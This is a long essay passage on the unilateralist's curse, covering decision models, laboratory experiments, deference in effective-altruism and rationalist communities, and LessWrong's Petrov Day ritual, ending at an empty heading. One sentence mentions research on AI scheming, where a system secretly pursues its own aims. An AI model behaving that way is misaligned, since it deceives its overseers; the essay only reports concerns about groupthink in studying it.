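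People who never thought of a plan can be mistaken for opponents of it. The blog essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* discusses organizations that want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems whose mental states may matter morally. It recommends asking how likely others are to have thought of a plan, why they might not have, and, if they have, why nobody has acted on it. Suppose twenty people could carry out a plan, but each had only a 10% chance of thinking of it. Someone who has thought of it should expect about two of the other nineteen to have done so too. The silence of the rest is no evidence against the plan, because they never considered it. The claim that a lone large funder has no peers relies partly on this kind of reasoning.

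A simple count of capable people exaggerates the case for restraint most when an idea is unfamiliar, and less when it is obvious. If a plan would occur to any competent person within an afternoon, the agent should assume that many of the others have considered it.

Two groups may also appear to share a goal, such as preventing AI systems from suffering, but disagree about how much risk to take. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that groups more willing to take risks will tend to act alone more often, and may also carry out their plans less well. Such a group may act without having overestimated the value of acting, and the other may hold back only because it prefers safer bets. Groups whose goals differ in this way may need to bargain, because averaging their estimates will not resolve a disagreement about what is worth risking.

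In laboratory studies, researchers can ensure that everyone has the same goal. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) did this in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants usually acted too often, as the theory predicts. They held back more when only a few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. Someone who believes they have few peers may therefore already be cautious, even though the formula gives them a low threshold. These results are strong evidence about people who differ only in what they know, but they cannot show how often this is true of real colleagues.

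### The case for counting only those able to act

Bostrom and colleagues argue that limiting the group to people who can take the step is practical because those people are often relatively easy to identify. Their models can work even with very crude rules, as long as it is clear who belongs to the group. In one example, the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. This cancels the bias toward action because height is unrelated to optimism.

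A fixed boundary also makes the result harder to manipulate. A founder cannot add sympathetic friends to the group, and an incumbent cannot add sceptics who had no opportunity to act. If membership depended on competence or shared values, both would have much more room to argue about who belongs. People who were able to take the step and considered it are also the right group for the narrow purpose of deciding how much to infer from others' inaction, since someone who never had the option did not turn it down.

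Even this boundary can move. The original paper's example of cooling the planet involves twenty technologically advanced nations. Armstrong observes that most cities could probably afford such a project too, which would make the group much larger. Similarly, how many people can found an AI lab depends on how much money a lab needs and who will lend it.

Even if we knew exactly who could act, that would not show that they alone should decide. If five nations could cool the planet, a majority vote among them would stop the most optimistic government from deciding for the other four, but it would give no say to the countries that lack the technology and would have to live with the new climate.

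## Whether people act alone too often or too rarely

Even if everyone agreed on who the peers are, it would still be unclear whether they need a warning against acting alone. The warning helps only if they now do so too readily, and it does harm if they are already too hesitant.

The model can show roughly how much is at stake when five agents face steps worth +1 and −1 equally often, with the same errors as before. In the basic model, they act on any estimate above zero, but shyness, custom or fear of blame might make them wait for a higher one.

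| Lowest estimate on which agents act | Chance a harmful step happens | Chance a good step never happens | Average gain per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | Almost 0% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 11% | 3% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1% | 42% | 0.29 |
| 3 | Almost 0% | 89% | 0.05 |

A warning that raises every member's threshold for acting by 1 doubles the gain of a group whose members used to act on any estimate above zero. The same warning cuts the gain by a third if members already waited for an estimate of 1, and eliminates most of it if they waited for 2.

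Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, raised the possibility that people already do unconsciously what the principle of conformity recommends. The instinct to go along with the group might supply about the right amount of caution where anyone can act alone, even though it looks like a fault in someone who is reasoning alone. If so, adding a conscious rule would make people too cautious.

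### Hornbein's case against a general warning

David Hornbein went further in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (April 2020), arguing that people act alone too rarely in most areas of life.

He starts with historical figures who defied those around them and did great good. Ignaz Semmelweis urged his fellow physicians to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom, Oskar Schindler protected Jewish workers from the Nazis, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

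Most of these cases are poor tests of the principle, because the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about the facts. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's goal. Bystanders who shared it had good reason to fear for their own safety, so their inaction was not evidence that a rescue would do harm. Petrov is remembered for holding back rather than acting. Semmelweis's case fits better, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but a hospital can try hand-washing on one ward and stop if it does not help.

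Hornbein then argues that powerful forces already discourage people from acting alone. He cites the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which many people gave a plainly wrong answer after hearing others give it. He also points to loyalty to friends and tribe, and to the punishment of dissenters, which ranges from execution and prison to lawsuits and the quiet loss of funding or promotion. He thinks the most important obstacle is the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything.

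Unlike the other obstacles, that difficulty makes good ideas rare without making people hesitate over ideas they already have. If good ideas are rare, a larger share of the ideas people have will be bad, which is a reason for more caution. The social pressures support his argument much better, because they can stop someone from acting on a good idea.

Hornbein concludes from these claims that applying a principle of conformity everywhere would slow progress further. This follows if existing pressures are already strong enough to cancel the curse, but he measures neither the pressures nor the curse. He is surely right that some people are too timid. It is harder to say whether the typical person with a risky plan is too timid, and the answer probably differs a great deal between a junior employee and a wealthy founder.

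He makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where he thinks particular caution is justified. But he says people in those areas already understand the potential harm, and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. He advises anyone who wants to stop a project to argue from its specific harms instead of citing a general rule.

The claim about altruists is doubtful. Lewis and colleagues open their study of the curse with a team that synthesized and published the genome of horsepox, which other researchers might not have done for fear of helping someone make a weapon. Scientists in such cases usually mean well and disagree about the danger.

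The advice to argue from specific harms is good and compatible with taking the curse seriously. Someone who has studied a project's harms in detail may still be the most optimistic of twenty people who have done so.

### What history can show

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede much of this. They write in their 2016 paper that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have done more good than harm. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of their contemporaries and of existing institutions.

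Bostrom and colleagues go further in the 2013 draft, where they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. They call this "embarrassing for our argumentation", and the published version leaves out the Galileo example.

Their first defence is that the record may be misleading. Unilateral successes may have been rarer than failures but more extreme, so people remember them better. This could well explain why unilateral action seems to work more often than it does, but it does not show that unilateral action was harmful overall, because a few extreme successes can outweigh many small failures. If nine unilateral actions each lose 1 and a tenth gains 20, the ten together gain 11.

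A fair test would need a list of unilateral actions compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out. Lists of heroes and lists of disasters, such as the introduction of rabbits to Australia, can't provide that because their entries were chosen for their outcomes.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the principle could be sound even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far. They give two possible reasons, which lead to different advice.

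One possible explanation is that two errors partly cancelled out. If scholars in past centuries were far too deferential to authority, the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Removing only the curse would then have made things worse. The paper compares this to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

The other possible reason is luck, since an unwise bet can still win. Luck is unlikely to last over hundreds of separate bets, but the 2013 draft suggests that these bets may have been connected. If the results all depended on whether science and innovation turn out to be good for humanity, many people over many generations were in effect making one large bet that has succeeded so far.

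If acting alone has turned out well in the past because of luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now, because that luck may not continue. If it turned out well because people's habit of deferring to others offset the tendency to act alone too often, adopting the principle helps only where that habit has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have happened in science, where honours now go to those who are original and first, so there may be little or no bias left against acting alone.

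Whether people act alone too often or too rarely probably depends on the act. A scientist earns credit by being the first to publish a surprising result. The same scientist may fear losing a grant for criticizing the funder, a fear reported in *Doing EA Better*, which members of the effective altruism community wrote anonymously. A warning about the curse could therefore improve the decision to publish a dangerous result but worsen the decision to criticize. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the strength of biases against acting alone varies with the setting, and they claim only that the principle of conformity should decide matters where the curse is stronger than those biases. People who mention the curse in an argument rarely try to show that it is.

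### Protections that already exist

Armstrong looks for the counterweight in institutions rather than in people's temperaments. He mentions the idea, associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, that inherited institutions embody collective wisdom and restrain dangerous tendencies. He relies only on the weaker claim that institutions adapt to problems they have faced before. Courts, markets, politics and academia can get useful results from biased people by setting them against one another.

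His three exceptions are areas where institutions have had little chance to adapt. The first is tail risk, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Because such disasters are rare, memories fade between them, and institutions develop safety reviews in response to more ordinary accidents. With little data, people also have to rely on theoretical models, which give very different answers.

This disagreement makes the curse worse. In the basic model, at least one of five agents takes a step worth −1 in 58% of cases. If their typical error is twice as large, this rises to 84%.

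Armstrong's example of weak regulation is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s had no efficient way to detect and control pollution, so nobody was likely to catch a mistake by the product's designer. The designer should therefore have been much more careful. He thinks companies today have the same duty wherever corruption or mismanagement makes regulators ineffective.

New technologies often have no regulation. Armstrong worries most about large technology companies, because they can release a product to a huge number of people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large group, for example by automating an entire profession, governments are unlikely to manage to withdraw it. Smaller companies need to worry less about the curse, since regulators can more easily deal with their products after release.

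If restraint depended only on the number of agents able to act, bloggers and small founders would have to show the most. By Armstrong's reasoning, the few organizations whose mistakes nobody else can correct should be the most restrained, which is much closer to what critics such as Sempere want.

Armstrong places future AI in all three categories, but specifies that he does not mean the AI of 2016. He and Hornbein agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest, since both think a general warning is out of place in most of life. They disagree about the dangerous exceptions, where Hornbein expects people to understand the harm already and Armstrong thinks past experience is least useful. Armstrong's assumption seems safer for a new technology with little data.

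### What rational agents would do

So far the model has taken the amount of caution as given. Rational agents would work it out themselves by considering only the case in which nobody else acts, since only then does their own choice determine the outcome.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through this reasoning using a 1998 analysis of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any one juror can prevent a conviction. A juror's vote therefore matters only when all the others have voted to convict, and a sensible juror takes that into account.

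In the earlier example of a group of fifteen, the agents' impressions of a risky paper are right 75% of the time. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so an agent wants the paper published if it is more than 50% likely to be good.

The obvious rule is to publish whenever one's impression is favourable. But if everyone follows it, an agent's choice matters only when the other fourteen stay silent, which means they all had unfavourable impressions. Each unfavourable impression triples the odds that the paper is harmful. The agent's own favourable impression cancels one of them, leaving odds of about 1.6 million to 1 that the paper is harmful. The agent should therefore stay silent, contrary to the rule.

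Never publishing fails too, because silence would then provide no evidence. Agents with a favourable impression should therefore publish only some of the time.

Call the probability that they publish s. Any one agent then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75s if the paper is good and 1 − 0.25s if it is harmful. Agents will leave the choice to chance only if publishing and staying silent look equally good to them. That requires the silence of the fourteen others to cancel their own evidence, which favours the paper by 3 to 1:

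3 × [(1 − 0.75s) / (1 − 0.25s)]^14 = 1

The answer is s = 0.145, or about 15%. A harmful paper then appears with probability 1 − (1 − 0.25s)^15, and a good one goes unpublished with probability (1 − 0.75s)^15.

| How fifteen agents decide | Harmful paper appears | Good paper never appears | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each publishes on a favourable impression | 99% | Almost 0% | 49% |
| Each reasons about being decisive | 43% | 18% | 30% |
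| One agent decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Rational agents do much better than naive ones, and their risk stops growing with the size of the group. Even with thousands of agents, a harmful paper would appear only about 42% of the time, because each agent becomes less willing to publish as the group grows. The familiar claim that harm becomes almost certain as the number of agents rises is therefore true only of agents who ignore what they could infer from others' silence.

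These percentages depend heavily on how sure agents want to be that the paper is good. If they wanted a two-thirds chance, a harmful paper would appear only 19% of the time, but the group would miss 52% of good ones.

The fifteen careful reasoners do worse than a group that lets one arbitrary member decide. Together they have more information than any one agent, but they cannot combine it, and whether a paper appears depends partly on chance.

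The result is less discouraging if people can tell strong evidence from weak. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, agents' estimates vary in strength, so they can act only on the strong ones. When good and bad steps are equally common, five agents who all use the best threshold gain 0.43 per occasion, compared with 0.34 for a lone agent and 0.47 for a majority vote, so separate caution works nearly as well as voting. In either version, people who can safely talk to one another have little reason to rely on private caution alone.

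### How people behave in practice

The calculation is a useful guide to behaviour only if people reason this way, and the evidence is mixed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms bidding in American federal auctions were very good at avoiding the winner's curse. It also cites jury experiments by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in which individual jurors responded to the unanimity rule much as the theory predicts, but the theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well.

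*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), an economics paper, reports that the winner's curse appears consistently in laboratory experiments. In a 1989 experiment, construction managers with bidding experience did no better than students. People tend to improve with practice, and the paper quotes a conclusion from the same year that the curse is probably strongest in new markets and those with a high turnover of participants. But it points out that practice can't help with decisions people make only once, such as selling a company or taking a lawsuit to trial.

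Publishing a hazardous result or founding a laboratory is usually a decision of this kind. People making these decisions also get much poorer feedback than bidders in an auction. A firm that overpays for an oil field will eventually see the loss in its accounts, but someone who publishes dangerous information may never learn whether anyone used it.

Auctions are only an indirect test because bidders want a profit for themselves. The eight experiments by Lewis and colleagues tested the curse directly. The professionals, who also included elected policymakers and lawyers, responded to scenarios, while laypeople played economic games. Three supplementary studies added 847 participants. Lewis (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in March 2025.

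People usually acted too often because they were willing to act when their own information only slightly favored it, even though others might have known more. Fear of sole responsibility made them less willing to act, but this effect was usually weaker. The findings for professionals, including the AI researchers, come from hypothetical situations in which a mistake had no consequences for them.

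Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation written for a course in July 2025, reconstructs one of the economic games. A reward is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. Each player privately receives a tip naming a box and the chance, from 51% to 100%, that the tip is right. Players must decide how reliable a tip for box B has to be before they insist on that box.

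How reliable a tip must be before a player should insist on box B depends on the size of the group. With three players, the tip should be at least about 75% reliable. With forty, it should be at least about 96% reliable, because someone will probably receive a very reliable tip if box B is correct.

Real players hardly adjusted their thresholds to group size. Baldava estimates that the average threshold was about 76% in groups of three and 77% in groups of forty. If every player used those averages, a group of three would wrongly open box B in about 17% of the rounds in which the reward was in box A, close to the rate at the best threshold. A group of forty would do so in about 89% of those rounds, compared with 6% at the best threshold.

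These figures are approximate, since the simulation uses simple curves fitted to the experimental results. Real players also differed from one another, which would make the problem worse in large groups, because the least cautious player decides.

Raising the reward from one cent to a dollar made players somewhat more careful. Baldava estimates that it raised their average threshold by about 4 percentage points, which would bring the average in a group of three to about 80%. That is above the best threshold, and such a group would miss the reward in box B about 27% of the time instead of 18%. In a group of forty, players would still be far too ready to act after the same increase.

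If real decisions resemble the game, a warning about the curse helps most when many people could take the same action and none of them has thought about how many others could take it. The warning could easily do harm in a small group that already takes the decision seriously. The usual advice to be wary of acting alone does not distinguish between these situations.

The game leaves out most of the pressures that concern Hornbein. Players decide privately and do not risk a job or a friendship by insisting on box B, so their behaviour cannot show how much conformity stops people from acting alone elsewhere. The game also leaves out the rewards for going first. A scientist can win a prize for publishing first, and a company can win customers by releasing a product before its rivals, which may make them more willing to act than any player in the game.

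## Deference and the appearance of agreement

The players in those laboratory games could not see what the others were doing. In a real community people watch one another, and many of them follow what others do, so other people's inaction is weaker evidence that a project is a bad idea. If ten capable people turned a project down but nine of them were following the tenth, an eleventh person has only one independent opinion to go on, although there appear to be ten.

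People defer in two ways. Someone who defers in belief adopts another person's view because that person probably knows better, as most patients do with a doctor's diagnosis. Someone who defers to authority follows another's decision because a job, a law or an agreement requires it. A programmer may build the feature her manager wants even though she thinks customers would prefer a different one, and she can say so. Almost everyone needs both kinds of deference, since nobody can investigate every question alone and large projects need somebody to settle disputes.

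People can follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" by deferring to authority without agreeing with it. In practice, though, they can come to believe what they were only supposed to obey. A researcher who has spent years working on her director's assumptions may start to state them as her own conclusions, and a listener would then count her view and the director's as two separate opinions when they are only one.

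### How copying hides evidence

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so later agreement adds no evidence. Suppose fifteen people decide in turn whether a project is good or harmful, and both are equally likely at the start. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier decisions, but not the impressions behind them, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

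The first person can only follow their own impression. If the second person's impression matches the first decision, they make the same decision. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. If the first two decisions agree, a third person with the opposite impression should still go along with them, because the first decision cancels the third person's impression and the second is still some evidence. Everyone after them is in the same position, so they all follow, whatever they privately think. If the first two decisions differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third person.

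The chances for the first two people are:

Both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595

Both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195

The 0.15 and 0.35 come from the coin tosses. About 25% of the cascades that start here (0.195 / 0.79) settle on the wrong answer. The odds are the same after each restart, and a group of fifteen almost always enters a cascade. A majority vote among fifteen people who had each judged alone would be wrong only about 5% of the time, so copying loses most of what the group knew, even though everyone behaved reasonably.

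An outsider who sees only the decisions can badly misread them.

| What the outsider sees | What it implies about the project |
|---|---|
| One person judged alone and declined | 2.3 to 1 that it is harmful |
| Fifteen people declined in a cascade | 3.1 to 1 that it is harmful |
| Fifteen people each judged alone and declined | About 330,000 to 1 that it is harmful |

Suppose the outsider has a favourable impression of the project, also with a 70% chance of being right. Fifteen independent refusals would far outweigh that impression. If the refusals came from a cascade, however, the impression would almost balance them, leaving odds of 1.3 to 1 that the project is harmful, and an outsider who is right more than about 75% of the time should go ahead. The objection that nobody else has done this can therefore be overwhelming or slight, and the number of people who declined is not enough to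 tell which.

Agreement can also come from good reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions and rationality. They note that philosophers and economists doubt how far the theorem applies to real disputes, partly because real people start from different assumptions.

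The damage in the example comes from people hiding their impressions, not from following the group. If each person went along with the majority but also said what they privately thought, the fifteenth would know all fifteen impressions and could decide with an error rate of about 5%. The group loses little knowledge when people comply in action, as long as they voice their disagreement.

### Following one leader

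Deference also has an advantage where the curse applies, because a group that follows one person no longer acts on its most optimistic member's estimate. The "tallest decides" rule of Bostrom and colleagues is a crude example. With five agents and a step worth −1, it cuts the chance of harm from 58% to 16% without any discussion of the step's merits.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the rule gives no protection against the tallest member's own errors and biases, and they doubt that many people would accept it. In the basic model, suppose the tallest member overrates every step by 1, and steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common. The tallest member then goes ahead with half of the harmful steps, and the average gain per occasion drops from 0.34 to 0.24, barely above the 0.21 that five agents achieve by acting freely. If the same person were one voter among five, the average gain from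 a majority vote would fall only from 0.47 to 0.46. Under the rule, a tallest member who underrates every step by 1 does just as badly, because they miss half of the good ones.

Choosing leaders by height wouldn't favour optimists, but communities tend to choose them by fame, which might. A person may attract followers by making bold, confident claims, and the group then adopts that person's bias along with their judgement.

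The curse returns when there are several leaders. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if everyone obeys national law, the nations themselves face the problem, because the one with the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to permit it. Similarly, five communities that each follow their own leader are equivalent to five agents, and the chance that one of them takes the harmful step is again 58%.

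### How much do these communities defer?

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) described a strong habit of deferring in the effective altruism (EA) movement. Savoie, who co-founded the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, traced the habit partly to the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose work drew many members into EA. GiveWell's premise is that judging charities takes a full-time team, so a typical donor does best by following the team's advice. But Savoie often met highly involved members who also deferred on which cause or career to choose, without having looked into it.

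Savoie argued that people should defer less as they learn more. A newcomer with an unrelated career does well to follow GiveWell. His example of excessive deference is an imaginary member of the movement who has studied it for several hundred hours and knows of promising projects that most people have missed. But she gives her money to the EA Funds because professional grantmakers have more experience, so her knowledge doesn't affect where the money goes. Savoie also separated questions of fact from questions of value. GiveWell knows far more than a donor about malaria, but it has no such advantage in deciding how much extra income is worth as much as a life.

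Savoie relied on his own impressions, and several people disputed them. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked which cultures EA was supposed to be more deferential than. In his experience, EA members were more willing than graduate or law students to admit that they were deferring, and might not defer any more often. Another commenter answered that EA members defer a lot by the movement's own standards. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought that more members should defer less, particularly about when advanced AI will arrive.

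Elsewhere on the EA Forum, a member who had spent time in several communities thought that people defer far more in environmentalism than in EA, and significantly more in academia. Someone with nine years in physics and materials science disagreed, saying that published papers have to cite evidence, whereas EA members sometimes defer to bloggers with no expertise. Although nobody measured any of this, the comparison is a fair answer to the complaint that EA is unusually conformist. But it doesn't make an EA member's silence stronger evidence against a project, because that depends on whether the member thought about the project.

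Stefan Schubert, another participant in the discussion of Savoie's post, believed that many members defer too little. He argued that people generally give their own beliefs too much weight, and that EA has probably not moved far enough from that habit. When someone asked for examples, he mentioned people who pursue less effective projects and critics who overlook how much thought others have given to an issue. He admitted that readers who disagreed with him about which projects and criticisms were good would not accept these as examples.

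Schubert's rule of thumb was to give other people's beliefs the same weight as one's own. A commenter objected that this mishandles independent evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, study different evidence, and reach 70% and 60%. Averaging gives 65%, but their combined evidence supports about 78%. If they had both relied on the same report, the second opinion would add little. So even someone eager to defer has to find out what the other person's view is based on.

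*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey on one such question, when advanced AI would arrive. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on this question. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Both were at least twice as common as any other answer. The next most common answers included Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

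Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in deference. Those who named themselves may also have absorbed a forecast from their friends without noticing. The results still count against the idea that everyone defers to the same person, but they also show many people relying on Cotra, a forecaster who worked for the field's largest funder. People who take their date from her do not add independent forecasts.

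### Deferring to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, along with Bostrom, did the most to develop and spread concern about AI risk. That makes him an obvious person to follow, and arguments about deference in the rationalist community often focus on him.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, has written two essays on the subject. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), he granted that deferring often makes sense, then listed what can go wrong. Someone who copies a conclusion doesn't acquire the reasoning behind it, so they can't tell which new facts should change it. People who intend to defer anyway have less reason to look for new information. A group whose members defer to one another counts the same evidence several times, and its members all make the same mistakes. If people also choose whom to follow by how many followers someone already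 has, those with many followers gain more, and the problem grows.

His second essay, *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), gives examples from his own field. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger from AGI, but suspects that deference to him led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. He also thinks the apparent consensus that AGI will arrive within a decade is partly unreal, since many people hold the view only because others do.

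Benson-Tilsen asks people to say when they are deferring. He does not ask them to stop, which he considers impossible. If someone says "I think so mainly because Yudkowsky does", a critic can check whether Yudkowsky really holds that view and examine his argument for it. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an EA Forum post, makes the same request and offers sample wordings, including one for people who have no view of their own and don't know whom to trust.

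Such labels would prevent an observer of the fifteen-person cascade from counting fifteen independent opinions. The evidence in the followers' private impressions would still be lost unless they revealed those too. A commenter worried that people who only name their source may stop defending their views with arguments. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should, where possible, give both the real cause of a belief and the best argument for it.

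Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's strategy, thought the essay let people off too lightly. He said he had seen the strategic mistakes at the time and argued against them. He also said that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these questions first. Dai held Yudkowsky partly responsible for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote very confidently and did not explicitly discourage it. Benson-Tilsen replied that mastering even one of the questions would take a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer.

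Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) had earlier argued against giving those estimates special weight. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI with the wrong goals was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, who also takes the risk seriously, worried that newcomers were accepting this from Yudkowsky or from others who deferred to him.

He listed several of Yudkowsky's predictions as overconfident. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology (machines that assemble things atom by atom) "no later than 2010", and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he pictured a few programmers with little computing power making a sudden breakthrough, but progress since then has relied on enormous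 amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked. In a later comment, he conceded that they did not sufficiently support his main claim, that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. He still thought they showed a substantial bias toward dramatic predictions. As evidence that people defer to Yudkowsky, he cited the strong reaction to the essay announcing near-certain doom, which contained no important new arguments. The reaction is suggestive, but a vivid essay can also upset people who don't defer to its author.

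An opponent in the same discussion replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that people who never make large claims have no failures to point to. The opponent also thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and noted that the EA community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

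Both could be right, since a person can be excellent at finding important questions and poor at estimating probabilities. The curse arises from errors in estimates, so Garfinkel's warning is more relevant here than the praise for Yudkowsky's originality. But the opponent also pointed out a problem with following Garfinkel's advice. Forecasters who adjust their views toward everyone else's before speaking will tend to have better records than those who publish their own first impressions, so a community that defers to the forecasters with the best records may end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring to others.

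### What people did because of deference

The best evidence that deference changed anyone's actions comes from people describing their own choices. Benson-Tilsen says that if asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, he should have answered that it was mainly because Yudkowsky did. He also found the subject interesting and knew mathematics, so he might have chosen it anyway. He was recalling his motives nine years later, but he has little reason to invent an unflattering one.

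Denise Melchin, a member of the EA movement, wrote in *My mistakes on the path to impact* that she had focused far too much on working at EA organizations. She recalled that from 2015 people commonly said the movement was short of talent. *Illustrated summary my mistakes on the path to impact*, another member's digest of her essay, says she applied for only about seven jobs, all at EA organizations, after her degree and a summer internship, and did not start what she called a real job until almost three years after graduating. This is good evidence that she searched too narrowly, but weaker evidence that deference was the cause, because Open Philanthropy had also offered her a trial in 2018, which would have encouraged anyone.

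Savoie said that more experienced people and organizations had advised against starting both Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX, and he considered both extremely valuable. He wrote this in June 2022, about five months before FTX collapsed. His account of Charity Entrepreneurship, his own organization, is first-hand but hardly neutral. He didn't explain why anyone had objected to FTX, so its collapse doesn't show that the advisers foresaw the problem. His examples also leave out people who followed such advice and started nothing.

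Claims about the whole field have much weaker support. Benson-Tilsen says only that it "sort of seems like" people put too little effort into arguing against building AGI. A field of mathematicians and programmers might have preferred technical research without deferring to anyone. The survey gives some support to his claim about the consensus on AGI, since many respondents named Cotra, but a belief that spreads through copying can still be true.

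Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar argument about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by tracing the computations inside it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In 2024, two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave the more mundane explanation that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. Someone who picks a topic because it is funded is not deferring to anyone's judgement, though the choice may look like deference from outside.

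An article in Transformer describes a field whose members often share funders, offices, friends and partners. David Krueger, an AI professor, reported that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article also quotes researchers who fear groupthink in studies of scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compare those studies with research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into what they saw.

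People have good reasons to work this way, since even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI, and people who know each other can collaborate without lengthy vetting. But people who read the same things and talk to the same colleagues can make the same mistake without deferring to each other. Kokotajlo distinguished this from deference in the discussion of Savoie's post. The effect is similar for someone trying to learn from the silence of twenty AI safety researchers, because the researchers' judgements are not independent in either case.

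### Petrov Day on LessWrong

Each year on 26 September, LessWrong commemorates Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false. In 2019 the site's administrators put a red button on the front page and sent launch codes to 125 users they trusted. Entering a valid code would take the page down for a day. The administrators presented the exercise as practice in not taking unilateral action.

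*Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button, some by accident or without knowing what it did. Eighteen went on to enter codes, but none had received a real one, and the page stayed up. This was a demanding test, because even if each of the 125 code-holders had only a 1% chance of using their code, the page would have gone down 72% of the time.

The result is weaker as evidence of what the code-holders believed. One found the code in a spam folder after the deadline and wondered how many others had done the same. The administrators had also intended to name anyone who succeeded. A person may leave a button alone out of conviction, fear of embarrassment or lack of interest, and an observer can't tell which.

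Commenters also doubted that the ritual had much to do with the curse, because pressing the button seemed to offer the public nothing. One suggested that the administrators promise $10,000 to an effective charity if somebody used a code, and keep that person's name secret. A defender replied that many people had probably felt tempted. Jeff Kaufman, for instance, had considered selling his code, which could have raised money for a good cause, but dropped the idea after others told him it was a bad one. He may have deferred to them, or their arguments may have persuaded him.

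A supporter of the ritual argued that practising even a small act of restraint might help, because members of these communities regularly ignore warnings that their projects are dangerous, and more of them will hold powerful positions in future. Another commenter feared that the ritual would give people false confidence, because refusing to press one kind of button is weak evidence of how they would behave with another.

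In 2020 the administrators made the threat of exposure explicit. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020) reproduces the email they sent to 270 users, which explained that each person's code was different, "so that it will be clear who nuked the site". One of the 270 used a code and took the page down. In a group that size, if each person had just a 0.26% chance of doing so, the page would have been as likely as not to go down.

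The EA Forum joined the exercise in 2021, and 100 users of each site received codes that could take down the other. In *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), an organizer on the EA Forum team reported that some people loved the activity while others sharply criticized it, and apologized to anyone it had distressed. One critic argued that the ritual reversed Petrov's example, because he suffered professionally for refusing to do what was expected of him, whereas the ritual threatened to shame anyone who did not conform. Defenders answered that Petrov acted alone only in relation to his commanders, and that his restraint spared the rest of humanity from one side's mistake.

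*Clarifying the Petrov Day Exercise*, written by an EA Forum user who received a code, proposes that people should choose whether to take part. The ritual would then feel less like a social experiment and give participants a chance to affirm their values. Opting in would also make their restraint easier to interpret, since someone who never asked for a code may leave it unused only because they were busy that day.

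## Warnings of harm in career advice and grant decisions

A warning about the unilateralist's curse has much more force when it comes from someone with a job or a grant to give than when it comes from a forum commenter, who can't stop the other person from carrying on. A careers adviser can persuade a graduate never to start a project, and a grantmaker who fears harm can deny a project the money it needs to exist.

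### What 80,000 Hours advises

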